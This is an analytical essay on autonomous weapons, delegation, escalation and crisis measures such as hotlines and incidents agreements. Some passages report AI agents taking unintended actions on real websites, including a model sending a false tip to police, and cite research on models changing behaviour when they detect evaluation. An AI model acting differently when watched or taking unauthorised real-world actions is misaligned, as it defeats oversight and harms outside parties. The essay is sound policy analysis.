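In October Anthropic described further unintended actions on real websites. In July a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report this. If a navy needed two months to learn what its vessel had done, it could not answer a rival's question about it the same night.

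None of these systems was a weapon, and armed forces may separate their tests from the outside world more carefully. But the incidents are strong evidence that even a system's developers can be wrong about what it is connected to.

Automation bias among the people who supervise a system can also lead a state to overrate its control. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting good advice because a machine gave it. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target in an imaginary scenario, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to both errors than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

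The result suggests that soldiers need not become uncritical users of AI. It is weaker evidence about an exhausted targeting officer in wartime, because the survey took about 12 minutes and no lives depended on it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that military training caused the difference. They also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A navy might therefore be least prepared for a mistake by its vessels after a year without one.

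Telling officers to distrust machines would not solve the problem. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a malfunction when his early-warning system showed incoming American missiles. But in 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

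Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects the balance between these errors to change over time. Users tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then may trust it too little even after it has improved. He also argues that armed forces have strong reasons not to hand full control to machines, since they want their weapons to work and their leaders want to decide when a conflict escalates.

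Those reasons make a state less likely to give up control knowingly, but they do less to prevent it from losing control without noticing. War also gives armed forces a reason to use systems before testing them properly. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider this plausible but think it depends heavily on how much speed and performance a force would lose by being careful.

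Approval can also become a formality in a long chain of command. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) extends to AI agents the "zone of indifference", a term from research on human organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. When agents pass a task down a chain, each may accept an instruction that breaks no rule but departs a little further from what the person who set the task wanted.

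In the blockade, a commander might tell a planning program to keep a channel clear. That program sends a patrol program an instruction to stop every approaching boat, and the patrol program sets a vessel to treat any boat that does not turn as hostile. The commander approved the first instruction but would be appalled by the last.

A person who supervises such a system may end up taking the blame for it. Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to predict her path. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had not been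 watching the road, so she was partly at fault. But putting her in that position did not give her effective control of the car, and the same would be true of a person supervising a weapon.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The most serious recent case in which people may have overestimated their control is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on the country. American forces were using Maven, a system from the company Palantir that analyses images and other data to help identify targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

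The cause is still in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

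The officials and Palantir could both be right. Outdated information can mislead a person whether it comes from a program or a paper file, and an officer can rely too much on software that is working as designed. Amodei's point that a human makes the final decision is about formal authority. To have effective control, that person would also have needed recent information about the building, any warnings that colleagues had raised, and enough time to consider both.

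The pace of the strikes gives reason to doubt that there was enough time. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If 20 people worked through 1,000 targets in a day without sleeping, each target would get, on average, less than half an hour of one person's time. But many more people may have worked on the Iranian targets, and planners had probably prepared some of them before the war.

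The most useful evidence would be the history of that one target: when the images were taken, who received warnings, how long each reviewer spent on the file, and whether and how Maven changed the target's priority. Without that history, Minab is good evidence that a human's final approval does not prevent a terrible mistake, but weak evidence that AI caused this one. Iranian officials could not have learned from the damage alone whether an American had deliberately chosen a school or had approved a target based on outdated information.

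### When an opponent sees an order that nobody gave

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, asked whether a country should interpret an attack on its forces by an autonomous system as a signal from the other side's leaders or as an accident. They pointed out that attacks by human crews raise the same question. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States called it a mistake by the ship's crew, but Iran called it deliberate. Some historians think Iranian leaders feared that Washington was entering their war with Iraq, and that this fear helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire about two weeks later. A government that mistakes an accident for an ordered attack can therefore be frightened into ending a war as well as provoked into retaliating.

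RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an early wargame that explored this problem. China faced the United States and its allies, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, published an account of the moves. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. This baffled the American side, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

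Nobody had died yet, so China's moves may have seemed low-risk to the players who made them. But Japan and the United States now considered China's behaviour unacceptable and sank a crewed submarine. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on both fleets.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa account suggests that two slower misunderstandings also mattered. The American side could not work out the objectives of China's AI, and the sides disagreed about how serious it was to destroy a machine. The game also gave states a reason to hand decisions to machines, because Japan and the United States relied more on human decisions, which made their moves less escalatory but left China with the initiative. This was a single exploratory game from six years ago, so it shows how such a crisis could develop but not how likely one is.

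Other research suggests that uncrewed systems can make a crisis safer. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, military participants retaliated less when they lost a drone than when they lost a crewed aircraft. An article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, contrasts his findings with a later report's prediction that automated systems will cause escalation, but notes that the report's argument is largely conceptual and lacks real cases.

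One real case supports Lin-Greenberg. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board, and he suggested that an Iranian officer had made a mistake. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, however, said they had fired deliberately. If so, Trump was excusing a deliberate attack, though this helped to keep the peace.

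The blockade example is more dangerous because the machine kills people. The owner of an uncrewed vessel may care little about losing it, but that does not calm a country whose sailors the vessel has killed.

More recent experiments have tested whom people blame when a machine causes harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI more harshly than the user on every measure, including blame and how far each had caused the harm. When explaining their answers, 26% mentioned intent or whether the harm was foreseeable, and 20% mentioned the AI's autonomy.

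Studies of weapons are less consistent. In some, people blamed a military operator less as the machine became more autonomous. In another, people blamed human-operated drones more than autonomous weapons. Older evidence also suggests that harm itself makes people see intent. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that 82% of participants thought a company chairman had intentionally harmed the environment as a side effect of seeking profit. When the side effect helped the environment, only 23% thought he had helped it intentionally.

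The participants in these studies were ordinary people assigning blame, not officials judging an enemy government in a crisis. An official may well think that a machine fired the shot and still believe that the enemy government wanted it to. The AI models in Payne's nuclear games mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression, so using software to assess the other side's intent would not necessarily help.

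### How far the comparison with nuclear delegation holds

The blockading navy's rules for its vessel resemble Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders. In both cases, people at headquarters decide in advance when to use force, and a distant commander or vessel has to determine whether the conditions are met. The delegated authority can take effect when communications are lost, and the other side may not know about the delegation.

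Both can also be hard to recall. Horowitz and Scharre note that leaders who agree to a ceasefire may be unable to stop autonomous systems that are out of contact. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, which British and American troops fought two weeks after negotiators in Europe signed a peace treaty.

People and software follow instructions differently. Eisenhower's Joint Chiefs could limit nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity" and expect an experienced officer to understand what they meant. An engineer has to turn such a phrase into thresholds or train a model on examples, and either method may fail in situations nobody foresaw. An officer who finds the order strange can also ask what it is for. An AI system may be able to ask too, but only if its designers have taught it to recognise that something is odd.

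Copies of the same software are also more likely than human commanders to fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that institutions' failures may become correlated when they depend on shared models. If one patrol vessel mistakes a flare for gunfire, every vessel with the same software may do so under the same conditions. Several simultaneous attacks would look much more like the result of a coordinated order than a single shot would. An observer who assumed that accidents happen independently would wrongly conclude that so many attacks could not be accidental.

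Speed makes this worse. If a duty officer needs three minutes to reach headquarters, a vessel that can fire every ten seconds could fire 18 times before anyone answers. Two autonomous forces could also respond to each other before either government learned what had started the exchange. Grechko was impatient in 1962, but he had time to look for Pliyev and talk to another general.

Software also lacks a commander's fear of war, and that fear may have helped Arkhipov and others to hold back. But fear can also make a commander more likely to attack, as it may have done with Savitsky. Horowitz notes that tired or angry people make deadly mistakes, and a vessel with no crew can wait to be fired on without risking anyone aboard. This is an advantage only if the vessel's owner has programmed it to wait.

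Another advantage of software is that engineers can test it in 3,000 realistic blockades, which nobody could do with a naval officer. If it never fires wrongly in 3,000 independent simulated encounters, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate in such encounters is below 0.1%. They can then change one detail at a time to find out what makes it fail, and record every step.

The result applies only to encounters like the simulated ones, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which advanced language models adjusted their behaviour after detecting that they were being evaluated. Anthropic's incidents show the opposite danger, because models that had been told they were in a simulation took harmful actions in the real world. A military model trained on thousands of simulated wars might treat the first days of a real war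 as another simulation.

Fujimoto and Benz list further limits to the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical facilities and changed over decades, while AI is digital and changes quickly. An armed force may therefore depend on a supplier that does not know how the force is using its model, and the version deployed at sea may differ from the one that passed the tests.

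### Records and recall

To avoid overrating its own control, a state should start by recording who has authorised each system to do what. The record would name the person responsible and state the area, permitted targets, time limit, software version and rules for a lost link. In the blockade, the minister would have learned from it that no officer had to approve a shot once the link failed. After an incident, a government with such a record would avoid the confusion that Khrushchev faced over the U-2.

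The navy also needs to test its safeguards, because a record can describe one that does not work. Officers could jam a vessel's link without warning the crew that supervises it, then measure how long it takes to stop the vessel. They could also send false alarms to the people who approve shots and count how many those people reject. This would test how carefully they check alarms, in conditions closer to their real work than those of a survey.

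The vessel could also hold fire or return home whenever it loses contact. This would have saved the coastguard boat, but it would also let an enemy break the blockade with a jammer. This is the always/never dilemma, with less at stake than in nuclear war. If the patrol vessel is lost because it held fire, the state loses only a machine, so the case for holding fire is much stronger than it would be for a weapon on which the country's survival depends.

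Records could also help an opponent, but only if the opponent believed them. A government might publish a digital fingerprint of its log every hour and reveal the relevant part after an incident. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered the log since that hour, but not that the log was complete or true when the system wrote it.

### Markings, hotlines and an incidents agreement

It is hard to show an opponent that a machine acted alone. Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals to show their level of autonomy. They admit that states would need strong reasons to mark the systems truthfully, and that even operators have misunderstood what their own systems were doing. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of uncrewed craft in Asia, separates what an outsider could check from what would be difficult to check.

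| Outsiders could check | Outsiders could not readily check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and movements, if they can detect the craft | Whether a person or software is steering it |
| Markings, lights and radio broadcasts | The rules it follows for opening fire in an emergency |
| For some craft, whether it carries weapons | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |
| Whether it follows agreed rules in everyday encounters | Which state controls it, and how that state would react to losing it |

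An "autonomous" mark is therefore only a claim by the owner. It might still help, because a rival who sees it knows a malfunction is possible and has a reason to ask before retaliating. The study also recommends giving uncrewed craft a way to signal that their owner has lost control. In the blockade, such a signal would have been more useful than a permanent mark, because the coastguard would have known that no person was in command of the vessel that night.

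A hotline would be most useful combined with good records, because the minister in the example would have sincerely given the rival's president a wrong answer. The best first reply might be that the navy has ordered its other vessels to cease fire while it finds out what happened. The rival could check whether the vessels it could see had stopped firing.

Horowitz and Scharre combined several of these measures in a proposed "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave near other countries' forces, provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas and create channels for consultation, possibly including a hotline. Its main attraction is that other states could observe a craft's behaviour even though they could not inspect its code. Horowitz repeated the proposal in 2026 and suggested building on existing US-China talks on incidents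 at sea.

The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to CNAS, it made collisions between the two navies less frequent and less severe but did not end them. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones. The United States and China have their own agreements from 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters have continued. Breaking a rule can even make things worse if the other side treats it as grounds for escalating.

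These measures may also be least reliable in a crisis, when states need them most, so an incidents agreement is better suited to preventing a crisis than to controlling one. Under the 2024 study's proposal, either side could suspend most of the measures at any time, and scenario exercises described in War on the Rocks suggest that they may not work in a full-blown crisis. States might want to use uncrewed craft at that point because losing one is less serious than losing a crew.

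Few people have worked on the idea. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed a $100,000 grant to CNAS. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on such measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before.

After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed at a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments have not decided whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

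If the text requires effective human control, it could push armed forces to find out whether they have it. It could also make an opponent more likely to misjudge intent. If every state has promised that a person approves each attack, an attack by a malfunctioning vessel will look more like one that someone ordered. The rules would reduce this danger if they also required states to report losses of control and to consult after an incident.

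### Secrecy and the excuse that "the machine did it"

Armed forces have good reasons to dislike these measures. If a vessel signals that it has lost contact, an enemy learns that its jamming has worked. An enemy can also learn from detailed rules for opening fire how close it can come without being attacked. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote two arms control scholars who make this objection more generally, arguing that the transparency needed to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that the other side can exploit.

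The objection is strongest against publishing code, thresholds or the exact response to jamming, and much weaker against a hotline, a named contact or a promise that uncrewed craft will not fire first. Horowitz and Scharre point out that states could make such a promise without an agreement, by telling rivals that an autonomous vessel will fire only if fired upon. Rivals would then know how to avoid a fight, though they might still provoke the vessel to learn how it reacts.

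A government could also exploit doubts about control by ordering an attack and blaming the software. The 2026 experiments on blame suggest that some of the public might accept this, since participants judged the AI more harshly than the person who had given it the task. The excuse would become more believable as real malfunctions became more common. But if victims treated every claim of malfunction as a lie, they would retaliate for real accidents.

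States could make the excuse less useful by agreeing that a system's owner must stop it, investigate and pay compensation whether or not anyone ordered the attack. The victim's government could then demand a remedy without first proving intent. The *Vincennes* case is a partial precedent. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on the airliner, without admitting legal liability. But that settlement took almost eight years, and a government that wanted to sink a particular ship might be willing to pay the compensation.
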